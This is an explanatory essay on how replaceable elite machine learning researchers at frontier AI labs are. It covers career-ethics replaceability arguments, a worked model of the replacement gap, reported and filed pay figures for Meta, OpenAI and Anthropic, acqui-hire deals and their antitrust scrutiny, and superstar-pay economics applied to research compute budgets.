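# How replaceable are elite machine learning researchers at frontier AI labs?

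## What does it mean to say that a researcher is replaceable?

In career ethics, a worker is replaceable to the extent that things would have turned out the same with someone else in the job. People with an offer from one of the companies building the most advanced AI often rely on this idea when they reason that someone else will take the job if they decline it, so their taking it changes little. This reassures those who fear that the work is harmful, but it should trouble those who hope that it does good, since by the same reasoning the good would happen without them. The argument seems most plausible for jobs with many applicants, and less so for the few machine learning researchers whom several companies try to hire at once with offers far above ordinary pay.

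### The work and the worry

A frontier lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company or a division of one that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Computing power is scarce even at the richest labs, so much of the research consists of deciding which ideas to test and what to conclude from the results. Some researchers work on pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training a language model, in which the model learns from very large amounts of data. Others work on the later stages, where further training on selected examples and graded tasks teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems. Still others, who are half researchers and half engineers, keep clusters of many thousands of chips busy on a single training run.

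Most of this is capabilities work, meaning research that makes models more capable. Labs also employ people on safety work, which aims to make models less dangerous. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), a guide from the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, gives reasons to think capabilities work is dangerous. Fast progress leaves less time to reduce the risks from very powerful systems, and one of the labs could build the system that causes a catastrophe. On this view, the overwhelming majority of lab jobs, including sales and fundraising, probably speed up progress. 80,000 Hours in 2024 ranked scaling up models highest and work after pretraining well below it. That ranking is now dated, because labs have since moved much more computing power into the later stages. The guide also gives reasons for doubt. Slower progress now might mean a more sudden jump later, once the world has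 more chips, and an unusually responsible lab that moves fast might reduce the danger from careless ones.

### From charity work to harmful jobs

The replaceability argument developed in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their time and money. The philosopher William MacAskill gave it an academic form in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). His example is Sophie, a graduate who could save ten lives a week as a charity worker. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she doesn't take the job, someone slightly less efficient will take it and save nine. Sophie therefore saves only one more life a week than would have been saved without her. MacAskill used this to argue that many graduates would do more good by taking a well-paid job and giving away much of the salary, because whoever held that job in their place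 would probably keep the money.

He then applied the same reasoning to harmful work. Suppose Sophie can earn most as an engineer at a petrochemical company. If she didn't take the job, someone else would, so she makes other people worse off only if her work there leads to more carbon dioxide than her replacement's would. MacAskill thought this was unlikely and that she might even cause less, since she cares about the harm and the typical petroleum engineer does not.

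Extending that example to machine learning is risky. A company's emissions hardly depend on how gifted one of its engineers is, but a frontier lab selects researchers for their ability to advance capabilities, which is the progress that critics fear. A researcher who is better than their replacement therefore produces more of that progress.

Early articles from 80,000 Hours put the argument more bluntly than MacAskill did. *Just what is making a difference* argued that competition for conventionally ethical careers is so stiff that the runner-up would be nearly as good, so the difference a person makes by entering one is "almost zero". The article exempted people with "particularly special talents", which makes its argument hard to apply to elite researchers. *The replaceability effect*, which discussed investment banking, called it a "slightly dodgy" assumption that the person who gets the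 job is better at it than the next in line, because the choice among top candidates is probably close to random. It still concluded that some harm remained and that nobody should take such a job without expecting to do something pretty good with it.

In July 2015 Benjamin Todd, co-founder of 80,000 Hours, partly retracted the argument and apologised. Readers had been using it to dismiss the harm done in one job and the good done in another. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) rejected both uses in most circumstances. The argument implies that a person's true impact is smaller than it looks, but not how much smaller, and a large harm may still be large when halved. Todd gave three reasons why the reduction might be modest. The employer may find nobody else at the same salary, the top candidate may be much better than the next, and the person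 who would have taken the job is now free to do something else. His evidence for the second reason was that employers often complain that good people are hard to find, which is suggestive but doesn't measure the gap between candidates.

80,000 Hours judged that the replaceability argument "isn't that strong" for lab jobs in particular. An offer is some evidence that the person would do the work better than the next candidate, and so would do more harm if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that labs are short of talent.

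### The replacement gap

The replacement is the person who would hold the post if the first-choice candidate declined or left. The replacement gap is the difference between what the first-choice candidate would contribute in the post and what the replacement would. In Sophie's case, the gap is one life a week.

The gap between the best candidate and the runner-up depends on how ability is spread among the people who might do the job. For 80,000 Hours' *How replaceable are the top candidates in large hiring rounds?* (2019), Robert Wiblin simulated random pools of applicants and compared the best with the second best. When ability followed a normal distribution, the bell curve that roughly describes height, the gap shrank quickly as the pool grew and levelled out at about 0.3 standard deviations. When ability followed a log-normal distribution, in which a few people are many times better than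 the rest, the gap widened as more people applied. A larger pool has more near-equals but is also more likely to include someone exceptional, and if ability varies widely enough, the second effect is stronger and more applicants would make the top candidate harder to replace.

Replaceability depends partly on how many people an employer is hiring. With ten posts to fill, Wiblin found that the difference between the tenth and eleventh applicants was only a twentieth of the difference between the top two, so an employer can truthfully report having many candidates of similar quality. That gives the tenth-ranked applicant reason to feel replaceable, but not the top-ranked one. If the top applicant declines, the employer has to hire the eleventh-best instead, which is a bigger loss than hiring the runner-up for a single post.

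Wiblin was very unsure which curve describes real jobs. He suspected the spread is wide in academic research, but warned that measures such as citation counts probably exaggerate it. Employers also misjudge people, and the gaps shrank when he added such errors to the model.

### The full difference

The gap is only part of what changes when someone accepts. The rest depends on how long the post would have stood empty and on what two people, the candidate and the replacement, would do if they were not in it:

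**Difference made by accepting = replacement gap + work lost while the post would have stood empty + what the replacement does elsewhere − what the candidate would have done instead**

The replacement's other work is added because that person is free to do it if the candidate accepts. Suppose the post lasts *T* years and would stand empty for *d* of them if the candidate declined. Each year, the candidate would contribute *c* in the post or *a* elsewhere, and the replacement would contribute *r* in the post or *e* elsewhere. The difference made by accepting is then (*c* − *r*)*T* + *rd* + *e*(*T* − *d*) − *aT*.

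Both *e* and *a* have to be net figures, because people who change jobs leave one vacant and fill another. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, called the comparison of candidate and replacement the "Simple Analysis" and objected that one replacement sets off a chain of others. Nobody can follow such a chain far. *Replaceability with differing priorities*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the largest effect may come from a link in the chain where someone takes a job that would otherwise have gone unfilled.

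Being better than the replacement and sparing the employer a vacancy both favour accepting a job if the work is useful, but count against it if the work is harmful, since the candidate would do more damage than the replacement and do it sooner. The exception is a candidate who would do the harmful work less well or less eagerly than the replacement. In Bernard Williams's example, which MacAskill discusses, George has an offer from a chemical weapons factory and knows that the next man would pursue the work with far greater zeal, so George would reduce the harm by accepting. A researcher whom a lab hires at a premium for results would struggle to hold back in this way for long.

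In a hypothetical example, a lab is filling a two-year position. The candidate would produce 100 units of progress a year. The replacement would produce 80, but the lab would need six months to find them. If the candidate takes the job, the replacement would instead add 20 units a year at another AI company, after accounting for whoever would otherwise fill that job. If the candidate declines, they would do safety work outside the lab. Someone who thinks progress is useful values each unit at plus one, and someone who thinks it is harmful values each unit at minus one. Both value the safety work at plus 30 a year.

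| Part of the sum | Calculation | If progress is useful | If progress is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement gap | (100 − 80) × 2 | +40 | −40 |
| Work lost to the vacancy | 80 × 0.5 | +40 | −40 |
| Replacement's work elsewhere | 20 × 1.5 | +30 | −30 |
| Candidate's alternative, subtracted | 30 × 2 | −60 | −60 |
| **Difference made by accepting** | | **+50** | **−170** |

The candidate would produce 200 units in the post, but accepting adds only 110 to overall progress, so replaceability removes a little under half of the apparent effect. In *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020) discuss a "replaceability factor", true impact divided by apparent impact, which would be 0.55 here. Todd thought it "wouldn't be crazy" for a top candidate to have twice the impact of the marginal one, in which case replacement would at worst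 halve the effect.

If the replacement is exactly as good as the candidate and available on the first day, the gap and the vacancy both disappear. Accepting the job still adds 40 units, because the replacement spends the two years working somewhere else. So "someone else would do it" means "it makes no difference" only if the replacement is equally good, arrives at once and has nothing to contribute elsewhere. The last condition could roughly hold in a field with more able people than good openings, where the person set free can do little. Arden Koehler raised this possibility with Todd, who agreed that it would make the job-taker more replaceable.

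### Post, lab and field

Calling a researcher replaceable can mean that, if they left, somebody else would fill the job, the lab's results would not suffer, or AI progress as a whole would not slow.

Suppose the candidate in the invented example turns the lab down and joins a rival with an identical vacancy. The lab fills the post after six months, so the candidate is replaceable at the level of the post. But the candidate is not replaceable at the level of the lab, which gets 120 units over the two years instead of 200. The field loses nothing, since the rival gains what the first lab missed. If the candidate leaves capabilities work altogether, the field loses 110 units. That is more than the lab's loss of 80, because the replacement's old employer is worse off too.

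In *Replaceability arguments are overblown*, Kuhn observed that the trading firm Jane Street hires as many qualified people as it can find, so anyone who declines a job there leaves it one person short. Paul Christiano replied under the post that the returns to such work diminish across the trading sector, even if no single firm notices. As people leave the sector, firms should slowly lower their hiring standards and let others in, which makes up part of the loss.

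The size of that part depends on supply and demand. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* applies a textbook model in which one more willing worker lowers wages very slightly, so employers create some extra posts and some other workers leave. Each entrant adds *E*d / (*E*s + *E*d) jobs, where *E*d measures how strongly employers' hiring responds to pay and *E*s measures how strongly workers' willingness to take the job does. If the two are equal, one entrant adds half a job. Where an authority caps the number of posts, as with medical training places in Britain, the entrant adds none. For very specialised posts that employers struggle to fill, the model breaks down and the figure is probably close to one. Elite machine learning research looks more like a specialised post than a capped one, but counting jobs treats workers as interchangeable, which is in doubt for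 elite researchers.

An anonymous adviser quoted in 80,000 Hours' guide to lab jobs makes an argument with a similar problem. The adviser reasons that around 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2021, so one more person working on capabilities increases the total by one part in 6,000. That estimates one person's share of the field, but has no bearing on who would otherwise fill the post. It also counts every author equally, so if a small number of people account for much of the progress, it badly understates what the field loses when one of them stays away.

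## What have labs paid for researchers and their teams?

Labs rarely publish what they pay a particular researcher, and the available figures vary a lot in reliability. Some are filed, meaning a company gave them to a regulator and faces penalties if they are false. Others are confirmed, meaning someone involved in the deal has stated them publicly. Most are only reported, meaning journalists got them from unnamed sources, and some are disputed, meaning one of the parties has denied them. Nearly all the nine-figure sums are reported or disputed, while the filed figures cover whole workforces.

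### Before the bidding war

AI researchers were expensive well before 2025. OpenAI began as a non-profit, so it had to report its highest salaries to the US tax authorities. Its return for 2016 shows that Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led its research, was paid more than $1.9 million. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, by the education company DeepLearning.AI, cites a New York Times estimate that staff at DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, cost about $345,000 each. The article also reports top pay of up to $500,000 in 2017, and of more than $700,000 for the most senior software engineers around 2023. Sutskever's pay suggests that a few people were already earning several times the $500,000 figure.

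### Meta's offers in 2025

Meta sharply raised the bidding for researchers in the summer of 2025, when it set up Meta Superintelligence Labs and tried to staff it from rival companies. In July, WIRED reported that Meta had offered up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first year, and that at least ten people at OpenAI had received offers of this size. A Meta spokesperson replied that people were misrepresenting the size and structure of the packages, but many later articles repeat the $300 million figure without this denial.

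The evidence for "$100 million" signing bonuses is weaker. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on his brother's podcast in June 2025 that Meta was making giant offers to many of his staff, "like $100 million signing bonuses", and more than that in yearly pay. Altman was well placed to know what Meta had offered his staff, but he had an interest in making a rival look desperate. According to The Verge, Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was being dishonest, that only a small number of people in leadership roles could command such sums, and that the offers combined several kinds of pay and were not just signing bonuses. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers who had just left OpenAI's Zurich office for Meta, wrote that they did not get $100 million for signing on. *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build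 an AI superteam* (Lutz, 2025) also mentions reports that contradict the signing bonuses. None of this rules out a few packages worth more than $100 million. Meta disputed that such offers were common and that it paid the money up front.

Journalists have reported the pay offered to a handful of recruits. Bloomberg reported that Ruoming Pang, who ran the team behind Apple's AI models, would receive more than $200 million over several years. That was more than Apple paid any of its leaders except the chief executive, and Apple did not try to match it. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that Meta had offered about $125 million over four years to Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had left a doctoral programme to help found a start-up. Deitke declined, met Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and then accepted a new offer of about $250 million, of which as much as $100 million could come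 in the first year. Meta doubled its offer to the same researcher, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring ability from pay.

The largest sum reported for one person, and among the most doubtful, is Meta's offer to Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that the package could be worth $1.5 billion over at least six years if he earned the top bonuses and Meta's shares did extremely well. Meta called the description inaccurate. Tulloch turned the offer down but joined Meta a few months later. The pay of Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, is known only from alleged leaks. Mealha's *Million-dollar salaries, billion-dollar stakes* gives a salary of $1 million, bonuses of several million, and $100 million to $150 million in shares over five years.

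Such totals are usually the most a recruit could receive. Much of the money is in company shares, which an employer usually releases over several years to those who stay. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, mentions a researcher who left Meta in September 2026, only a year after joining on a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. If a six-year package paid out evenly, someone who left after one year would receive about a sixth of it. Meta's offers reportedly paid out faster, with some shares released immediately, so the fraction could be larger.

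Part of an offer may also replace what the recruit loses by moving. Meta, for example, compensated people for shares they forfeited by leaving their previous employer. A hypothetical researcher who gives up $40 million in unvested shares for a $100 million package is $60 million better off, but the press would report $100 million.

### What OpenAI paid to keep its staff

In August 2025 The Verge reported that OpenAI had responded with one-off awards to about 1,000 researchers and engineers. The most sought-after researchers received several million dollars, and a typical engineer received hundreds of thousands. The Wall Street Journal reported a lower maximum of $1.5 million for the company's retention bonuses. OpenAI also began releasing shares to new employees sooner.

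The Journal separately calculated that OpenAI's stock compensation in 2025 averaged about $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees. The calculation is more reliable than most reports of pay because it used figures OpenAI gave to investors, though OpenAI had not filed them with a regulator. After adjusting for inflation, the average was about 34 times that of 18 other large technology companies in the year before they went public.

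The average doesn't show how the shares were divided, and a few researchers with very large grants could raise it well above what a typical employee received. But the total is about $6 billion in a year, more than any plausible number of pay packages for star researchers would cost.

### Anthropic's accounts

The most reliable evidence about pay across a whole lab comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, filed on October 26, 2026. A company must file an S-1 with US regulators before it sells shares to the public. Before this filing, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, could not separate Anthropic's staff costs from its other expenses.

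Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). It spent $3.152 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026, nearly six times as much as a year earlier, and attributed the increase to the growth of its workforce. Stock compensation rose by $1.9 billion and cash pay by $510 million, so stock made up at least 60 per cent of the $3.152 billion.

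A week later Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which included accounts for the third quarter. Staff costs for those three months were $1.7 billion, which Kabir converts to $106,920 per employee per month. Over a full year that would be about $1.28 million per employee. The calculation uses the number of employees at the end of the quarter, so if Anthropic was still growing, the true average was a little higher.

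The accounts also suggest that roughly two-thirds of the $1.7 billion in staff costs was stock. Sacra's *Anthropic*, an analyst's profile of the company, gives third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 15 per cent, which implies an adjusted operating profit of about $2.54 billion. The actual result was an operating loss of $567 million. The adjusted figure leaves out stock compensation and non-cash charitable contributions, so together these must explain the difference of about $3.1 billion. Matching donations accounted for about $2 billion of it, which leaves roughly $1.1 billion for stock.

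Employees' gains can be very different from the cost shown in the accounts. Accountants generally value shares when they are granted and spread that cost over the period in which the employee earns them. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026. Shares worth $1 million on the first date would have been worth almost $16 million on the second, less some dilution from shares issued in between. In February 2026 the company arranged for current and former employees to sell $5 billion to $6 billion of shares at a valuation of about $350 billion. Some people with ordinary contracts have therefore made fortunes without any rival bidding for them. They are also expensive to hire away, because a competitor has to replace the shares they would forfeit.

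Anthropic can afford this partly because its revenue has grown even faster than its workforce. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) puts its revenue at $6.6 million per employee, second only to Nvidia among ten large US media and technology companies.

Anthropic spends much more on computing power than on people. In the first half of 2026, it spent a little under three dollars on compute and infrastructure for every dollar it spent on staff, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). In the third quarter the ratio was nearly six to one, because compute spending jumped to $9.863 billion. Both totals cover more than research, since the compute total includes the cost of serving customers and the personnel total includes everyone from researchers to sales staff.

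Anthropic tells investors that people matter to its prospects. It says it may use money from the share sale to hire and retain staff. It also lists the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a business risk, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a long commentary on the document, has a section headed "Anthropic Is Nothing Without Its People". The phrase adapts a slogan that OpenAI's employees used when its board dismissed Altman in 2023. Staff other than the co-founders will receive a special class of share that has no financial value but carries votes on certain matters.

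This is weak evidence that Anthropic depends on particular individuals, because technology companies routinely warn investors that losing key people would hurt them. Leaving out a risk can expose them to lawsuits. The pay figures are more informative because they record money Anthropic has committed, but they cover 5,300 people together, so they don't show how much the best 50 are paid.

### The few and the many

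Top pay in China is high but far below Meta's reported offers. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports figures that recruiters gave the Chinese outlet Tech Planet. In late 2025 a large technology company offered to triple the salaries of core engineers at leading start-ups, which had to raise pay to around 10 million yuan ($1.39 million) a year to keep them. By late 2026 specialists with three to five years' experience at labs such as DeepSeek routinely received at least that much in cash and shares. Senior DeepSeek researchers would not seriously consider an outside offer below 20 million yuan ($2.78 million). Recruiters see many contracts but earn more when pay rises, so these figures may be somewhat high.

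Converting the American and Chinese figures to yearly amounts makes the gap between the best-paid researchers and everyone else easier to see.

| Who | Pay per year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's largest offers, 2025 | Up to $75 million, averaged over four years | Reported; Meta disputes it |
| Matt Deitke at Meta, 2025 | About $62.5 million, averaged over four years | Reported |
| Senior DeepSeek researchers with outside offers, late 2026 | $2.78 million or more | Reported, from recruiters |
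| Core specialists at leading Chinese labs, late 2026 | $1.39 million or more | Reported, from recruiters |
| Average OpenAI employee, 2025 | About $1.5 million in shares alone | Reported, from company figures |
| Average Anthropic employee, third quarter of 2026 | About $1.28 million at a full-year rate | Calculated from filed accounts |
| Best-paid research engineers on Meta's ordinary scale, 2025 | $440,000 in salary; shares and bonuses can double or triple the total | Reported |

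Meta's largest offers come to nearly 60 times the average cost of an Anthropic employee, but very few people received them. WIRED counted ten or more offers to OpenAI staff, and Zuckerberg's memo announcing the new group listed eleven star recruits, not counting its two leaders. Mealha suggests that perhaps a few hundred people in the world can build frontier systems at scale, but gives no basis for the number. Even if that number is right, most employees of a lab the size of Anthropic are not among them. A person with an ordinary lab offer therefore cannot infer much about their own value from what Meta paid Deitke.

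### Buying a team without buying the company

Labs also pay for whole teams. In an acqui-hire, a company pays for a start-up mainly to get its staff. Traditionally, the buyer acquired the entire business, as Google did with DeepMind in 2014. Mealha puts the price between $400 million and $650 million, but Google never confirmed it. Since 2024, the largest technology companies have often instead licensed the start-up's technology and hired its leaders, leaving the company in existence.

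Microsoft set the pattern in March 2024 with Inflection AI, the start-up that made the chatbot Pi. Microsoft agreed to pay for a licence to Inflection's models, which Inflection could still use and license to others, and Inflection agreed not to take legal action over the hiring. Two Inflection co-founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, then left for Microsoft with most of the roughly 70 staff, each under a new contract. Press reports put the price at about $650 million, of which about $620 million was for the licence and $30 million for the promise not to sue. Inflection used the money to repay its investors with a modest profit, much as if they had sold the company, and carried on as an independent business with a new chief executive and a different product.

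Microsoft could probably have hired Inflection's staff without paying Inflection, because California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. In *Acqui-Hiring* (2013), written when the usual method was still to buy the whole start-up, the law professors John Coyle and Gregg Polsky examined why buyers pay in such cases. They argued that engineers who walk out on their investors damage their reputation with the people who would finance their next company, and that the buyer risks being seen as a predator. Paying the investors avoids this conflict. A licence also lets the recruits keep using methods and code that belong to their old employer, and makes a lawsuit over trade secrets less likely.

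A buyer that licenses a company's technology and hires some of its staff, instead of buying the whole company, can choose which people it wants and leave behind the products, debts and legal disputes. This is also faster, because US law requires companies to notify the antitrust authorities of most large mergers (the basic threshold was $126.4 million in 2025) and then wait, usually for 30 days. A non-exclusive licence combined with job offers generally falls outside this rule. So does a purchase of non-voting shares, which is what Meta bought in Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI models.

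The table lists the best-known deals of this kind. Most of the prices come from journalists' unnamed sources, but an investor in Groq publicly gave that company's price.

| Deal | Price | People who moved | What else the buyer obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | About $650 million | Suleyman, Simonyan and most of about 70 staff | Licence to Inflection's models; promise not to sue |
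| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | About $330 million | David Luan, other co-founders and part of the staff | Licence to Adept's models, software agents and some data |
| Google and Character.AI, August 2024 | About $2.7 billion | Noam Shazeer, Daniel De Freitas and others, about 30 people in all | Licence to Character.AI's language models |
| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | $14.3 billion | Wang and a small group of colleagues | 49 per cent of the company, without votes |
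| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | About $2.4 billion | Varun Mohan, Douglas Chen and others, about 40 people in all | Licence to some of Windsurf's coding technology |
| Nvidia and Groq, December 2025 | About $20 billion | Jonathan Ross, Sunny Madra and most of the staff | Licence to Groq's chip technology |
| Google and Hume AI, January 2026 | Not disclosed | Alan Cowen and about seven engineers | Licence to Hume's voice technology |

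The Groq and Scale AI deals are poor guides to what researchers cost. Groq designs chips, and Nvidia was paying for a technology that competed with its own. Meta paid $14.3 billion for almost half of Scale AI, a large business with many customers, so dividing that sum by the few people who moved would greatly overstate what Meta paid for each of them.

### What one team cost per person

Windsurf is a better case because more is known about where the money went. OpenAI had agreed to buy the company, which made an AI coding tool, for about $3 billion, but the deal collapsed. Google then paid $2.4 billion and hired about 40 people, or about $60 million per person hired.

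TechCrunch reported that about half the money went to Windsurf's investors, who received it for their shares, not for research. The other half, about $1.2 billion, was pay for the people who moved, which lowers the figure to $30 million each. Much of that was for the two founders, Mohan and Chen. If they took half of it, for illustration, the other 38 people would average about $16 million. Companies normally pay such packages over several years and only to people who stay, so the yearly cost would be lower still.

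Even $16 million would be too high an estimate of what the typical recruit's work was worth to Google, because the deal also gave Google a licence and kept the team away from OpenAI. About 200 employees stayed behind, and three days later another start-up, Cognition, bought the remaining business, including its product, brand and customers.

The Character.AI deal cost even more per person, at $90 million for each of about 30 people, but part of that money paid for shares. Shazeer owned a large part of the company and, according to The Wall Street Journal, made hundreds of millions of dollars from the deal. He received that money as a shareholder, and employees who stayed behind were also paid for their shares. The Inflection figure leaves out some of what Microsoft spent, because the reported $650 million went to the start-up and didn't include whatever Microsoft paid its new employees in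 salaries and shares. The price per person therefore doesn't measure the same thing in each deal.

### The antitrust question

US antitrust authorities have looked into several of these deals. In June 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating whether Microsoft had arranged the Inflection deal to avoid a merger review. The next month Reuters reported that the FTC had asked Amazon for information about Adept. In May 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Justice Department was examining Google's deal with Character.AI on similar grounds. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chair, said in January 2026 that the agency would take a closer look at acqui-hires in general. By then, none of these inquiries had led to a court case against a deal.

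In September 2024, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that Microsoft's hiring of almost all of Inflection's team, together with the licence, could count as a merger even though Microsoft had not bought the company. It cleared the deal because it did not expect a substantial loss of competition. The regulator in effect treated the team and its know-how as the main part of the business. But its decision concerned about 70 people who already worked together, and it does not imply that Microsoft would have struggled to replace any one of them.

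### How long acquired staff stay

A company that pays for a team may not keep it for long. In *Predictable Exodus* (2018), the economist J. Daniel Kim used US Census Bureau employment records to compare workers who joined established companies when those companies bought their high-tech start-ups with workers the buyers hired in the ordinary way. In the first year, 33 per cent of the acquired workers left, compared with 12 per cent of the ordinary hires.

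Kim attributed much of this to the fact that acquired workers, unlike ordinary hires, had chosen to join a start-up and not the company that bought it. He estimated workers' preference for start-ups from their former colleagues' career choices, and found that those who seemed to prefer start-ups were the most likely to leave. Acquired workers who left were also more likely to found companies, some of which competed with the buyer.

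The study covers full acquisitions, so its figures may not apply to a licence-and-hire deal. The people who moved from Windsurf to Google could each have refused the offer, which makes them more like ordinary hires, and they would lose a great deal of money by leaving early. But many of them had deliberately chosen a small company, and the founders can easily raise money for another. A buyer that wants several years of a team's work therefore has to pay people to stay as well as to join, and even a very large package may keep them for only a year.

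## What does a very large offer prove?

Offers of this size suggest that a few researchers are almost impossible to replace. In 2025 Meta could hire an experienced research engineer on its ordinary pay scale for about $1 million a year, yet it reportedly offered a handful of people up to $75 million. Its managers and the rivals bidding against them knew the field. A company with that knowledge would not pay that much for someone if a substitute would do nearly the same work for a fraction of the price, so the replacement gap must be large.

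Suppose a lab can hire the candidate for *P*₁ or the replacement for *P*₂, and their work would be worth *V*₁ and *V*₂ to the lab, respectively. A sensible lab picks the candidate only if *V*₁ − *V*₂ is at least *P*₁ − *P*₂. If the candidate costs $100 million and the replacement $5 million, the candidate's work must be worth at least $95 million more to the lab than the replacement's.

This reasoning is sound if the lab judges people well and wants them only for their work. But it measures the gap in dollars, and someone deciding whether to take the job needs to know the gap in research progress. How much progress $95 million represents depends on how much money the lab could gain or lose from the work.

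### Small differences in talent, large differences in pay

"The Economics of Superstars" (1981), by the economist Sherwin Rosen, explains how people of nearly equal ability can earn very different amounts. In a passage quoted by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, Rosen noted large differences in income between performers of the first and second rank, although "most consumers would have difficulty detecting more than minor differences". His explanation requires that audiences don't regard several mediocre performances as a substitute for one excellent one, and that recordings or broadcasts let a single performer reach the whole market at little extra cost. A slightly better singer can then take most of the sales. A better way of training models has a similar advantage, because a lab that finds one can use it on every chip it runs.

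Later economists applied the idea to employers. In an assignment model, companies compete for people of differing ability, and the most able end up at the largest companies, where their ability adds the most value. Suppose one company is worth $100 billion and another $10 billion, and that one manager would raise the value of either company by 0.2 per cent and another manager by 0.1 per cent. The managers add a total of $210 million if the better one works at the larger company, but only $120 million if they swap places. The larger company would pay up to $100 million extra for the better manager and the smaller one only $10 million, so the larger company can outbid the smaller one.

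Gabaix and Landier, in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, published in 2008, built a model of this kind for the chief executives of large American companies. In its simplest form, the pay difference between neighbouring ranks is about the scale of the operation times the difference in talent:

***w*(*n*) − *w*(*n* + 1) ≈ *C* × *S*(*n*) × [*T*(*n*) − *T*(*n* + 1)]**

Here *w*(*n*) is the pay of the executive ranked *n*, *S*(*n*) is the value of the company that employs them, *T*(*n*) is their talent, and *C* converts talent into a proportional change in the company's value. The pay gap between distant ranks is the sum of many such steps, and the steps near the top are multiplied by the values of the largest companies.

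Gabaix and Landier then used actual pay and company values to infer how much chief executives differ in talent. In their model, if the 250th-largest company, worth about $25 billion, could replace its chief executive, ranked 250th in talent, with the best one in the economy for a year at no extra cost, its value would rise by only 0.016 per cent, or about $4 million. Yet the top executive earns 530 per cent more than the 250th, a difference of about $44 million based on typical pay of $8.34 million in 2004.

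They also gave a simpler argument that hardly depends on the model. If a company worth $25 billion chooses not to hire a better executive who would cost $25 million more, it must expect that person to raise its value by less than 0.1 per cent. An offer therefore shows the least that the buyer thinks someone is worth to it, and a company that refuses to match the offer must think the person is worth no more than that to itself. Apple, for example, did not try to match Meta's offer to Ruoming Pang. The two companies could have agreed about Pang's ability and both acted sensibly, provided Meta stood to gain or lose more from the work.

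Terviö (2008), in *The Difference That CEOs Make*, also found that differences in chief executives' pay came mostly from differences between companies. The implied differences in ability were small and mattered relatively little to shareholders. Even so, these small differences could add up. In a 2003 version of the work, described by Gabaix and Landier, Terviö estimated that the economy would have lost $25 billion to $37 billion if the top 1,000 executives had all been only as able as the 1,000th. Those executives' total pay was about $5 billion.

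Pay should also rise and fall with the amount at stake, even if nobody's ability changes. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat tested this in *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, using years outside the original data. Between 2007 and 2009, average company value fell by 17 per cent and chief executives' pay by 28 per cent. Over the next two years, company value rose by 19 per cent and pay by 22 per cent.

The stakes at AI labs have grown far more than that. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at an annual rate of close to $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. That is about 90 times as much. If the value of skill grew in proportion, a difference in skill between two researchers that was worth $1 million a year to the company in 2023 would now be worth about $90 million a year.

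Evidence about chief executives is only a rough guide to researchers. A company has one chief executive but may employ hundreds of researchers, and research ability may vary much more widely. Gabaix and Landier also inferred talent from pay, assuming a competitive market. They thought true talent surely varies more than employers can detect. Their result shows that tiny differences in ability can produce enormous differences in pay, but it does not establish whether the differences in ability at AI labs are tiny.

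### What half a per cent is worth

Suppose a lab spends $20 billion a year on research compute, the computing power it uses for experiments and training models. Suppose also that a candidate would make that spending 0.5 per cent more productive than the replacement would. The lab would then get for $20 billion what would otherwise cost $20.1 billion, so it could pay the candidate up to $100 million a year more than the replacement without losing money.

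That gain can be compared with algorithmic progress, which lets a model reach the same ability with less compute. Suppose such progress cuts the compute needed to a third each year. Because improvements multiply, a gain of *g* equals ln(1 + *g*) / ln 3 years of progress. A gain of 73 per cent equals half a year, since two such gains in a row make a threefold improvement. A gain of 0.5 per cent equals 0.0045 of a year, or less than two days.

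| Gain over the replacement | Value to the lab per year | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $100 million | 1.7 days |
| 5% | $1 billion | 16 days |
| 50% | $10 billion | 135 days |

A research budget of $20 billion is plausible for one of the largest labs in 2026, but would have been too high a year earlier. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Both totals include the cost of serving customers. If 40 per cent of the 2026 total goes to research, that is $20 billion, which is more than OpenAI's entire 2025 compute budget of about $17 billion. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) puts the company's research and development spending in 2025 at $19 billion, but that figure includes more than compute.

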